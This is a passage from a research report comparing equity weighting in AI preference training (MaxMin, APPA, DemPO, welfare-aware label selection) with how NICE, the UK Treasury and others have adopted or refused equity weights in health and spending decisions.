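| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
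| Single reward, groups in ratio 10:1 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The users in the MaxMin experiment were evenly split, so the second row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin raised the lower of the two win rates in that row by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points, but with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The second group's drop in the last row is larger than these gains and appears in all three pairs. The harm from pooling groups of very unequal size is therefore better established than the benefit of MaxMin over pooling groups of equal size.

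The comparison also changes two things at once. MaxMin learns separate rewards and trains on the lowest, while the baseline learns one reward. A developer could instead learn separate rewards and train on their average, but these results don't show how much worse the lowest group would do than under MaxMin.

### Minorities with little data

MaxMin is meant to protect minorities, but it needs a good reward model for each of them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review task from the original experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. MaxMin approached parity between the groups only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

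The error in a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons therefore has about ten times the error it would have if it supplied all of them.

Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the error by sharing information between groups. One layer of the reward model is fitted on everyone's comparisons and extracts a few common features, which might correspond to brevity or a cheerful tone. Each group has its own weights on those features, so a small group's data only has to determine those weights. Training still raises the reward of the worst-off group, as in MaxMin.

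The table shows the average score for the minority on two tasks, writing film reviews and solving school maths problems. The last row uses the true preferences instead of estimates.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
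| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True preferences known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Every column uses the same welfare function, so the differences come from how well the developer knows each group's preferences. On the reviews, a minority with 1% of the data would gain 0.22 if the developer knew its preferences perfectly, and shared features provide 0.10 of that. On the maths problems, MaxMin does better once the minority reaches 15%. Its score is lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that training runs vary by more than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

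Maximin needs extra data because the developer has to identify the worst-off group correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate a sufficient amount of data for this, which grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group stands out from the others. Halving Δ multiplies this amount by 16. An average doesn't need the extra data, since it treats the groups the same whichever is lowest.

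### Spreading the weight over every group

Training on the lowest group alone ignores all the others at each step. *APPA* gives every group some weight and more to those that have done badly so far. It keeps a running average h of each group's reward, between 0 and 1, in which the latest step counts for 20%. The group's weight is then proportional to

e^((1 − h)/0.1).

The ratio between two groups' weights depends only on the difference between their running averages, so it matches the Kolm weight with α = 10. If one group is at 0.5 and another at 0.7, the first gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of the second. *APPA* puts these weights inside the exponentials of a log-sum-exp formula rather than just multiplying rewards by them, and in this example the effective ratio for a small gain rises to about 10.6.

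*APPA* replaces its weights with a plain average when the groups' rewards for a question are similar. It does this when a fairness index, 1/(1 + v²), is 0.99 or above, where v is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean.

If two groups get 0.6 and 0.7 on every question, their index is 0.994, which is above the threshold, so the worse-off group gets no priority. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used an earlier version of the method with a threshold of 0.9. Groups at 0.45 and 0.85 have an index of 0.91, so even that gap would have led to plain averaging. Papers that use such a threshold should also report how large the gap must be before the worse-off group gets priority.

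In the *APPA* experiments, a language model predicts how countries or American demographic groups would answer survey questions. One prediction has to serve all the groups, so their rewards conflict. Those rewards come from the same source under every aggregation rule, so the experiments isolate the effect of the rule. Across three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, *APPA* improved the lowest group's score by up to 28% over averaging the groups' rewards. In most configurations, it also had a higher overall score than training on the minimum reward.

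That is the clearest evidence here that the aggregation rule can matter, although 28% is the best result rather than a typical one. The scores measure how closely the language model matches a separate model's predictions of each group's survey answers. They therefore reflect agreement with a group's opinions, not how well the model helps its members with what they need.

### Similar formulas that don't weight disadvantaged people

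Some training methods apply the same mathematics to the qualities of an answer rather than to people. The Inada transformation, from the work on utility-inspired rewards mentioned at the start of this report, applies a curved function to each reward dimension separately. It is named after a condition in growth economics under which the first unit of something is extremely valuable and later units add almost nothing. The transformation therefore gives priority to an answer's worst quality, which may affect all users equally.

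*Balancing Act* introduces the Social Choice Language Model, which selects a reward function for a health programme with limited resources. A health worker describes in words whom the programme should favour, a language model proposes several reward functions, and a separate component chooses among them by their scores on objectives such as following the worker's request and avoiding side effects on other groups. Under maximin, this component chooses the function whose lowest objective score is highest, but a patient can still do very badly under a function that scores acceptably on every objective.

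Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO) weights people to restore representativeness. If women are half the population but a quarter of the annotators, each woman's judgments count three times as much as each man's, so that women's judgments make up half of the total weight. The weights would be the same if women were the better-served group. An equity weight would be a further adjustment, and a developer who combined the two into one number could no longer tell how much priority anyone was getting.

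### A fixed weight and a curve in one objective

Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (Ding and colleagues, October 2026), the method described at the start of this report, selects which comparisons get a human label. It combines a fixed group weight with a level-dependent one, each with its own setting.

A person's level U is the quality of the labels that represent them:

U = 1 − (sum of (guess − choice)² over comparisons without a human label) / M.

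Here M is the person's number of comparisons, the guess is the AI's probability that the person prefers the first response, and the choice is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A human label reduces the error on that comparison to zero. The objective is to maximise

J = Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + c)^ρ / ρ,

or the weighted sum of logarithms when ρ = 0. The fixed weight w is proportional to γ for members of a chosen target group and to 1 for everyone else. The exponent ρ is the p of the power mean, so ρ = 1 means no priority to low levels and ρ = −5 corresponds to an inequality aversion of 6. Ding and colleagues set the constant c to 0.5.

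The algorithm buys one label at a time and always takes the one that raises J most. The value of a label is approximately

s × w × (U + c)^(ρ − 1),

where s is the error that the label should remove. The true choice is still unknown at this point, so the algorithm estimates s from three stronger AI models. If the base model gives a response a 90% chance and the others average 40%, s is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.49.

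Suppose Ana is outside the target group, her level is 0.77, and a label would remove an error of 0.30. Ben is in the target group, his level is 0.90, and a label would remove an error of 0.20.

- With γ = 1 and ρ = 1, Ana gets the label, because 0.30 is more than 0.20.
- With γ = 2 and ρ = 1, Ben gets it, because his gain now counts as 0.40.
- With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, Ana gets it again. Her lower level multiplies her gain by (1.40/1.27)⁶, or about 1.8, which makes it 0.54 against Ben's 0.40.

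Ding and colleagues prove that buying labels one at a time produces the best possible set of labels for the estimated objective. Each person's largest errors come first, and each purchase raises that person's level, so the next label for the same person never improves the objective more than the last one did. Any mistakes in the estimates carry over to the choice of labels.

### What the weights did to the labels

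The main tests used Roleplay, a dataset of invented people whose preferences come from a language model. Each collection had 67 to 77 people, with about 600 comparisons per person. The budget covered 20% of the comparisons, and the target group was a random tenth of the people. Ding and colleagues also tested the method on OpinionQA, which contains real Americans' answers to survey questions. The table shows how label quality changed, in percentage points, when they raised γ from 1 to 2 and lowered ρ from 1 to −5.

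| Dataset | Target group | Average | Lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay, four collections | +3.7 to +4.1 | −0.1 to −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.1 |
| OpinionQA, four regions | +8.0 to +10.1 | −0.4 to −0.5 | +0.9 to +3.3 |

In Roleplay, the lowest tenth mostly lost when a chosen group had priority, though the downsides otherwise look small on these figures. Changing one setting at a time explains the loss. Doubling γ raised the target group's label quality by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of the budget, enough for human labels on over 70% of its comparisons. Changing ρ raised the lowest tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. When both changed, the main effect of the curve (ρ) was to limit the effect of the fixed weight (γ), since further labels became less valuable for the target group as its level rose.

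Targeting a disadvantaged group didn't solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test with the tenth of people who had the lowest estimated levels at the start, that group gained 3.3 to 3.8 points, but the lowest tenth at the end was 0.2 to 0.6 points worse off than under equal weights. The people who started at the bottom had moved up and others had taken their place, but the weight was still fixed on the original group.

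### What remained after training

Ding and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the labels and tested how well it predicted the same people's choices in new comparisons. They tried all four combinations of the settings on two collections. Two more rows show results for the same model, one when it was trained entirely on AI guesses and the other when it was trained entirely on true labels.

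| γ | ρ | North America: average | Lowest tenth | Target | Africa: average | Lowest tenth | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84.47 | 80.26 | 85.18 | 84.74 | 81.12 | 84.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 84.47 | 80.27 | 85.08 | 84.72 | 81.25 | 83.90 |
| 1 | −5 | 84.48 | 80.36 | 85.07 | 84.77 | 81.21 | 83.98 |
| 2 | −5 | 84.45 | 80.25 | 85.12 | 84.77 | 81.23 | 83.98 |
| Only AI guesses | | 83.38 | 78.45 | 84.06 | 83.36 | 78.40 | 82.25 |
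| Only true labels | | 84.81 | 80.72 | 85.24 | 85.01 | 81.82 | 84.06 |

The four settings differ by at most 0.13 points in any column. At ρ = 1, doubling the target group's weight lowered that group's score by 0.10 points in both collections, even though it had raised the quality of the group's labels by more than 9 points. Differences this small, from a single random seed, could easily be due to chance. The method of choosing comparisons had a larger effect. Under both main settings, the trained model scored at least 0.37 points higher on every measure than it did with random selection.

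The last row suggests why the weights had so little effect. With equal weights, the target group already scored 85.18 and 84.00, while a model trained on true labels for everyone scored 85.24 and 84.06. The target group had only about 0.06 points left to gain, so no weight could have helped it much. The lowest tenth had more room to improve, 0.5 to 0.7 points, and changing ρ alone raised its score by about 0.1.

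This null result may not hold for other models. When Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same North American data with γ = 2 and ρ = −5, the target group scored 81.7, compared with 86.9 for a model trained on true labels. This 5-point gap leaves much more room for a weight to have an effect, but they didn't repeat the four-way comparison on Llama. Doing so would better test whether equity weights in the training data still have an effect after training.

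### A strong exponent and a weak weight

An exponent of −5 corresponds to an inequality aversion of 6, slightly above the Dutch survey's median, which gave the worse-off group a weight of 2.6. In Roleplay, the same exponent gave a much smaller weight because people's levels were close together and the constant c brought their ratio even closer to 1.

| Scale | Lowest tenth | Average | Weight on the lowest tenth at ρ = −5 |
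|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay Africa, c = 0.5 | 0.771 | 0.819 | 1.25 |
| Roleplay Africa, c = 0 | 0.771 | 0.819 | 1.44 |
| Roleplay Africa, levels measured from random guessing, c = 0 | 0.021 | 0.069 | about 1,400 |
| OpinionQA Midwest, c = 0.5 | 0.239 | 0.427 | 3.9 |

These are the weights before any human labels. The lowest tenth gets a priority weight of 1.25, much lower than the fixed weight of 2 for the target group, which explains why the fixed weight dominated the Roleplay results. Even the English survey's median of 10.95 would give a weight of only 1.5.

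The third row sets the zero at 0.75, the level of a system that always guesses 50%, since one could reasonably treat that level as no information about a person. With the same people and exponent, the weight becomes about 1,400. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that c is part of the objective and tested values from 0.1 to 1. Over that range, a larger c raised the target group's label quality by about 1 point and lowered the lowest tenth's by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

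The theorem described earlier in this report, that a steep enough curve overrides the fixed weights, doesn't apply at these settings. It guarantees the override only when ρ is below a threshold that depends on how much the best possible minimum exceeds the second best. If those minimums were 0.871 and 0.870 in the African collection, the threshold would be about −6,000. The override may happen at a less negative ρ, since the condition isn't necessary, but a ρ of −5 is far from maximin.

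In OpinionQA, where the starting gap is wider and the weight is 3.9, the lowest tenth did gain, but much less than it could have. In the Midwest, moving from γ = 1 and ρ = 1 to γ = 2 and ρ = −5 raised the lowest tenth from 39.8 to 40.6 with estimated errors. When Ding and colleagues ran the selection with full knowledge of the true answers, the same change raised it from 44.2 to 59.8 without lowering the average.

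Directing the labels to the worst-represented people left the average unchanged because the base model was confidently wrong on more than a fifth of the questions. Each label used on one of those errors removed almost the maximum possible error, no matter whose it was. The welfare function made a difference of 15 points when the developer knew who was badly represented and less than 1 point when the developer had to guess. This agrees with the film reviews, where knowing the minority's true preferences helped the minority more than any change of method.

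### Minimum levels and the weights that achieve them

A developer may find it easier to set a minimum for each group than to choose a weight. Ding and colleagues show how the two are connected, first proving that maximising the average can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget is large enough to meet it. Suppose the developer has promised group 1 a level of 1 and has one label left, which could raise group 1 from 0.8 to 1 or group 2 from 0.4 to 1. Maximising the average gives the label to group 2, because the gain there is 0.6 instead of 0.2. If group 2 has a weight of 1, a fixed weight of more than 3 on group 1 gives the label to group 1 instead.

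In this example the promise protects the better-off group. A minimum and the fixed weight that achieves it serve equity only if the developer sets them for that purpose.

The second part of the theorem is more useful. If the groups don't overlap and some set of labels meets all the minimums, then there are fixed group weights at ρ = 1 for which at least one best set of labels also meets them. That set has the highest average of any set that meets them. The proof constructs the weights:

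1. In each group, buy labels for the largest errors first until the group reaches its minimum.
2. Spend the rest of the budget on the largest remaining errors in any group.
3. Give each group that received labels a weight of roughly 1 divided by the error that its last label removed.

If the last label reduced error by 0.1 in a protected group and by 0.4 elsewhere, the protected group's weight is 4. With those weights, the last label reduces weighted error by about the same amount in every group, so moving it can't raise the weighted total. To meet the minimum, the developer gives up, at the margin, four units of accuracy elsewhere for one unit in the protected group.

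The weights depend on the data, so a developer can't reuse them in the next training run. Two sets of labels may also have the same weighted total, and one of them could miss a group's minimum. A single γ for one target group may not be enough to meet several groups' minimums at once.

The same idea applies to choosing a policy for the fictional assistant. If group B must reach at least 0.60, Y has the highest average of the qualifying policies, and any fixed weight on B between 1.5 and about 6.7 selects it. If B must reach 0.70, only Z qualifies, and selecting it requires a weight above 6.7. A developer who promises B a level of 0.70 has in effect accepted that weight.

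When there are only a few policies to choose from, there may be no fixed weight that selects the same policy as a minimum. Suppose another policy, V, gives A 0.87 and B 0.56. If the minimum for B is 0.55, V has the highest average of the policies that qualify, 0.808 compared with 0.804 for Y. But no fixed weight selects V, because V scores higher than X only when B's weight exceeds 2, and at those weights Y scores higher than both. A developer who relied on weights would choose Y, which meets the minimum with a slightly lower average than necessary. Labels don't have this problem because each additional label for a group is worth less than the one before.

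Randomising between policies also restores the connection. If the developer used Y for 31.25% of conversations and X for the rest, B would average exactly 0.55 and the overall average would be 0.815, higher than under V. This mix is optimal at a weight of 1.5, where the developer is indifferent between X and Y.

Like Ding and colleagues' minimums, the floors and harm limits that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose amount to extra weight for the people they protect. The minimums apply to the average quality of a group's labels before training, while the floors apply to the benefit people get from the finished policy. Little of the change in label quality survived training, so a developer who promises a minimum should test it on the trained model.

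## How public bodies have used or refused equity weights

NICE, which decides what England's health service should fund, has considered weights for social inequality twice since 2020 and refused both times. In 2020 a working group concluded that there might be a moral case for valuing treatments more highly if they reduce inequality, but that designing such a rule needed more work. In 2023 a company reopened the question by submitting a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) as its main analysis of a new treatment. NICE issued a position statement in 2024, and a second working group gave its reasons in NICE's *Health inequalities modular update* (2025). NICE added the new rules to its manual in May 2025.

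### DCEA without the weights

Companies can now choose to include a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) in the evidence they submit to NICE. Under NICE's *Support document* (2025), those that do should divide England into fifths by neighbourhood deprivation and report the QALYs gained and lost in each. They should assume equal uptake across the fifths unless they have evidence otherwise. They can then report how much the treatment narrows the gap between the most and least deprived.

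NICE does not allow companies to weight those QALYs. It rules out both fixed weights for social groups and formulas, such as Atkinson's, that include an inequality aversion parameter.

NICE goes further than most of its counterparts on health inequality. It cites a 2024 review of 46 official manuals for assessing health technologies. Only India's manual recommended analysing health inequality, and it didn't explain how to produce the evidence or how to use it.

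### Why NICE refused

NICE's main reason for not using equity weights is that surveys of inequality aversion differ so much in method and result that it is unclear what they measure. It adds that nobody has established the conceptual basis for using them in its recommendations. It also worries that weights would build one set of social preferences into its analyses, that new studies would probably conflict with those preferences, and that the weights could be difficult to change.

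NICE accepts that people in the UK would give up some total health to reduce inequality, but it does not accept any estimate of how much. Leaving QALYs unweighted still gives every group a weight of 1, which most survey respondents rejected. If the right weight could be 2 or 7, that is a reason to be cautious about 7, but not obviously a reason to choose 1. The worry about lock-in seems stronger, since any company whose product gained from a weight would have a reason to resist attempts to lower it later.

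NICE consulted on the rules in January 2025. According to NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025), 26 individuals and organisations sent 135 comments. Eleven of the 26 were companies or trade bodies, and they sent 44% of the comments.

Respondents disagreed about weights, and NICE did not publish a count for each side. Some shared NICE's concern that survey estimates vary widely, or thought explicit weights too prescriptive and technical. Others replied that formulas like Atkinson's have a strong conceptual basis. They suggested temporary weights while NICE commissioned new research, as it had done when scoring a standard questionnaire on quality of life. NICE answered that its standard analysis needs values for quality of life, whereas committees can consider inequality without weights.

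### Discretion over the threshold

NICE's committees can accept a higher cost per QALY than usual if robust evidence shows that a treatment substantially reduces health inequality. When the rules came in, the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most they would normally accept, was usually £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

NICE does not define "substantially" or say how far the threshold can move. Committees consider the size of the effect, the uncertainty about it, the social group concerned and the causes of the inequality. More uncertainty normally means less flexibility. But a committee can be more lenient if good evidence shows that the data are poor because disadvantaged people face barriers to care or to taking part in research.

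A committee can't use this flexibility to recommend a treatment for deprived patients only, because that would give social groups different access. Inequality can therefore affect which treatments the health service buys, but not which patients with the same illness receive them. This matches the preference for equal treatment in the Leicester postal survey.

The threshold can also fall for a treatment that widens inequality. Some respondents called this essential, arguing that a threshold that could only rise would be biased and increase costs. Others objected that a lower threshold would discourage innovation and restrict patients' access to medicines. NICE kept the rule, reasoning that if it gives more value to treatments that reduce inequality, it must give less to treatments that increase it, other things being equal.

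The evidence is likely to be one-sided, because submitting a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) is optional and a company has little reason to volunteer one that would lower its threshold. At a workshop for 21 current and former committee members, some raised the risk that companies would submit only favourable results. NICE is looking for undemanding ways to identify treatments that widen inequality. So far it has found little evidence of such treatments, and the clearest examples are digital products that people in deprived groups may be unable to use.

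The results also depend on who is assumed to lose care when money goes to a new treatment. NICE notes that, according to the few available studies, the displaced care would have gone disproportionately to deprived groups. If so, a treatment that adds to costs and helps each fifth of the population, ranked by deprivation, equally would widen inequality. But those studies rest on strong assumptions, so NICE requires companies to assume in their main analysis that each fifth bears 20% of the loss. Companies then test two alternatives, in which the most deprived fifth bears 22% or 24%.

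### Two submissions in the first year

Researchers at the Centre for Health Economics, University of York, had developed the DCEA methods. In *CHE's health inequality methods used in NICE technology evaluation* (2025), the Centre expected the rules to make "a modest but real difference" to funding decisions.

NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, lists only two published cases since the update. The companies in both cases used the same online tool to estimate how patients are spread across deprivation fifths.

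- Pembrolizumab, for cervical cancer: the committee criticised the analysis for covering too broad a group of patients, explaining few of its assumptions and not testing them. But it also had evidence that cervical cancer is more common and kills more people in deprived areas. It accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and said that this could affect the acceptable threshold.
- Zanidatamab, for cancer of the bile ducts and gallbladder: the committee found no substantial difference between the fifths. It also noted how few patients were eligible, and concluded that the effect on inequality would be negligible.

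NICE expects one more case. It told the board it had expected the number to be low, because the rules are for exceptional circumstances and companies need time to collect data. The board paper doesn't give the size of any change to the threshold for pembrolizumab, so outsiders can't work out how much priority the committee gave to deprived patients.

### Why a large weight makes a small difference

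Suppose a treatment adds B QALYs and costs C pounds, and the health service could buy a QALY elsewhere for k pounds. The treatment therefore displaces C/k QALYs. Let s be each fifth's share of the gain, p its share of the loss and w its equity weight. The weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss when

C/B < k × (Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼpⱼ).

Using equity weights is therefore the same as multiplying the threshold by the fraction in brackets, which is the average weight of the people who gain divided by the average weight of the people who lose. Health economists call this fraction a health inequality modifier.

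*A Method for Comparing Health Inequality Impact Magnitudes* (Cookson, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that is much more common in deprived areas. The table combines these figures with the English survey's median inequality aversion of 10.95.

| Fifth of England | Healthy years expected | Weight | Share of benefit | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
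| Most deprived | 62.2 | 6.0 | 35.9% | 20% |
| Second | 65.5 | 3.4 | 33.5% | 20% |
| Third | 69.5 | 1.8 | 17.3% | 20% |
| Fourth | 71.1 | 1.4 | 8.2% | 20% |
| Least deprived | 73.3 | 1.0 | 5.1% | 20% |

The most deprived fifth has a weight of 6.0 here, instead of the survey's 6.9, because the gap in healthy years is slightly smaller. The average weight is 3.79 for people who gain and 2.73 for those who lose. The ratio of these, 1.39, is the modifier, and it would raise a threshold of £30,000 to about £41,700.

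The weight of 6.0 compares the most deprived fifth with the least deprived, but few treatments move health from one to the other, because some who gain are well off and many who lose are poor. Even a disease that occurred only in the most deprived fifth would have a modifier of 2.2. For a disease with benefit shares of 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%, the modifier is 1.09.

If the costs follow that same pattern, the modifier for the more typical disease is exactly 1, because the same mix of people gains and loses. For the sickle cell treatment, it falls from 1.39 to 1.28. This could change a decision, because Cookson and colleagues' hypothetical treatment costs £40,000 per QALY, which would be acceptable at 1.39 but not at 1.28, where the threshold is about £38,300.

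Cookson, Kaur and colleagues, in *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, calculated the modifier for hypothetical treatments of 1,336 diseases in England. They used hospital admissions to estimate who would benefit and assumed that the costs fall equally on every fifth of the population.

| Inequality aversion | Bottom percentile of diseases | Top percentile of diseases |
|---|---|---|
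| Medium | −4% | +18% |
| High | −7% | +31% |

At medium aversion, the threshold would rise by at least 10% for 142 of the diseases and fall by at least 10% for only two. These figures are for whole disease categories, so they are not estimates for real drugs, which often treat a narrower group of patients. Uptake can also differ between groups.

An 18% change is about as large as one the government made for other reasons. Under a medicines deal with the United States announced in December 2025, it agreed to raise the usual range to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. The upper end rose by 17% for all treatments, whether they narrow or widen inequality.

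The formula also shows how much priority a committee's discretion implies. If a committee raised the threshold from £30,000 to £33,000 for a treatment with the sickle cell shares and equal costs, the decision would imply an inequality aversion of about 2.7. One respondent to the consultation called such discretion a form of implicit weighting. NICE disagreed, because committees also judge uncertainty and the causes of the inequality, which vary from case to case. The implied number can therefore reasonably differ between decisions, but if NICE published it for each one, others could check whether committees treated similar cases alike.

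### The severity weights that NICE adopted

NICE's manual, as updated in March 2026, treats all QALYs as equal by default but gives more weight to QALYs from treatments for severe conditions. NICE measures severity by how much future health patients lose under current treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex.

| Weight on each QALY | Share of future health lost | QALYs lost |
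|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

If the columns give different weights, the higher one applies. For example, patients who could have expected 20 QALYs but can expect only 4 lose 16, or 80%. The number of QALYs lost gives them a weight of 1.2. If a drug for them costs £34,000 per QALY, the weight lowers this to about £28,300. If they could expect only 2 QALYs, the weight would be 1.7 and the weighted cost £20,000 per QALY.

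NICE's severity modifier is a level-dependent weight that rises in steps, but it ignores social disadvantage and past health. A wealthy 80-year-old who loses 5.7 of a possible 6 QALYs gets a weight of 1.7, while a younger patient from a deprived area who loses 8 of a possible 20 gets a weight of 1. Health economists in EEPRU's *Theme 3*, a research project on inequalities, are studying whether NICE would count the same disadvantage twice if a treatment qualified for extra weight on both severity and inequality.

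NICE introduced the severity weights in 2022 to replace the extra weight it gave to treatments at the end of life. According to its *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), NICE designed them to cover a wider range of conditions without causing a greater loss of health elsewhere than the old weight had. This constraint let NICE calibrate the weights against past decisions instead of a survey.

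In its later recommendations from a public dialogue on severe disease, NICE explains that it had enough evidence in 2022 to replace the old rule but needed more research on society's preferences. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation founded by the drug industry's trade body, has since surveyed people in England and Wales. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* reports that the public would start giving priority at much lower severity than NICE does, and would give more priority at almost every level of severity.

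The weights remain in force while a larger public study continues. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), the main phase of the study began in January 2026, and the final results are due by the end of 2027. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* puts the share of positive decisions at 87.0% since the change, up from 82.5% under the end-of-life rule. Those figures run to September 2025 and don't show how much of the rise the severity weights caused.

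NICE also weights QALYs by up to 3 for some treatments for very rare diseases, depending on how many QALYs each patient gains. So NICE accepts some QALY weights but objects to weighting by social group.

### Income weights in Britain and the United States

The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, the government's guide to appraising public spending, has included weights for income since 2003. In the 2022 edition, the weight on a pound is

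(median income / recipient's income)^1.3.

A pound counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median, and about 0.4 times as much for someone on twice the median. Even with this low exponent, the fourfold difference in income between the poorest and richest of these three people makes a pound count about 6 times as much for the poorest as for the richest.

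The Treasury justifies its weights on the grounds that an extra pound adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's, so even a utilitarian, who gives no priority to the worse off, would use them. The weights convert money into well-being, and their exponent comes from research on how quickly the benefit of extra income declines. This argument doesn't apply to QALYs, which already measure benefit.

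A November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on the costs and benefits of regulations, allowed but did not require American regulators to use almost the same formula, with an exponent of 1.4. President Trump revoked the revision on 31 January 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses, but it provides no weights.

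Labour and Conservative governments both kept equity weights in the *Green Book*, whereas in the United States one administration introduced them and the next removed them. The order that removed them was a general measure to reduce regulation, not a response to evidence about the exponent in the weighting formula. The British and American formulas are too similar to explain why only the British weights lasted.

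### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease

The Global Burden of Disease is an international study of how many years of healthy life people lose to illness, injury and early death. Its early versions, from the 1990s, multiplied each year by a weight that depended on the person's age:

0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age).

The weight peaks at about 1.5 at age 25 and is about 0.7 at ages 5 and 70. The study's founders argued that society loses more when young adults fall ill because they support children and older people. Critics objected to valuing people's health by their usefulness to others. The weights also did not favour the worse off, since age 5 gets a lower weight than age 25 even though a child who dies at 5 has had far less life than an adult who dies at 25.

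The Global Burden of Disease researchers dropped the age weights in the 2010 round, published in 2012, and have not brought them back. They wanted the study to measure lost health without also judging its social value. NICE's rules for distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) separate the two in a similar way. Companies report unweighted QALYs for each group, and the committee then decides how much any change in inequality matters.

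### Why some weights lasted

Neither public support nor the size of the weights explains which ones NICE adopted. It adopted severity weights before it had measured what the public wanted, but refused inequality weights after several surveys had found support for them. A severity weight of 1.7 changes the acceptable cost of a treatment more than inequality weights would for nearly any disease, even with high inequality aversion.

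Officials could choose both the severity weights and the *Green Book* weights without a survey about equality. NICE could set the severity weights to match the cost of an existing rule, and the Treasury could use research on income and well-being. Inequality weights had no earlier rule to replace, so NICE would have had to choose a number from the surveys and defend it. But taking a number from outside such surveys isn't enough to keep weights in use. The exponent in Circular A-4 also came from research on income, and the circular's weights still disappeared with a change of government.

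There are too few cases to distinguish between these explanations with confidence, and NICE may also have been wary of explicitly treating social groups differently. It has promised to review its position if significant new evidence appears. But it decided not to commission further research on inequality weights for now, although it is helping to commission a large study of public preferences about severity.

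## Whether an AI developer could defend unequal weights in public

When NICE refused equity weights, every QALY kept a weight of 1. If an AI developer refuses to choose weights, groups can still have unequal weights, because a group's influence on pooled training depends on how many labels it supplies, how consistently its members choose and which annotators the developer drops. Nobody chose these weights, and few people outside the company can see them. The simplest argument for setting explicit weights is that people can object to them.

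In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) give an example of an explicit choice. Their method, DemPO, weights annotators to make them representative, using the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. They set quotas for seven attributes, including age, religion and education, so that each category comes within 10% of its share of American adults. A lottery then picks among the 145-person panels that meet the quotas. The developer can train on one panel, or keep everyone and weight each person by their chance of selection, and neither option gives people more influence for labelling more pairs.

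Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and judged them against 75 principles gathered from a representative panel of Americans. Weighted training beat unweighted training under all six ranking methods they tried, and training on a single panel did best.

Anyone who dislikes the result can point to a quota and dispute it. But the developer can set quotas to match population statistics, while an equity weight of 2 has no such benchmark, so the developer has to give a reason for choosing it.

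### Justifying a weight to the people who lose

Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, sets out an account, developed with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, of what such a reason must do. He criticises two popular targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Both give too little guidance when an AI system deals with several parties, and both neglect the need to justify the system to the people it affects, who disagree about what is valuable. On this account, the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people endorse on reflection, not to identify the true ones.

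Equity weights are hardest to justify to the people who lose by them. If the developer of the fictional assistant replaces policy X with Y, each member of group A drops from 0.90 to 0.84. The developer needs to show them that the weight came from a process they could accept. Pointing to the higher weighted total isn't enough, because they dispute the weight itself. That process might also select a weight of 1, so the account supports explicit weights more clearly than unequal ones.

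*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, which may not mean adding them up. Suppose 80 users want one answer and 20 want another, and each of the 20 has a claim twice as strong. A weighted vote would give the majority its answer every time, by 80 to 40, while a lottery in proportion to the claims would give the minority its answer a third of the time. A developer who maximises a weighted sum can therefore acknowledge that a group's members have stronger claims and still never give them the answer they want.

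### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

One way to make a process fair is to have people choose before they know whether they will gain. John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance and predicted that people behind it would protect the worst off. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports weighted sums without extra priority for low levels, predicted that they would maximise the total.

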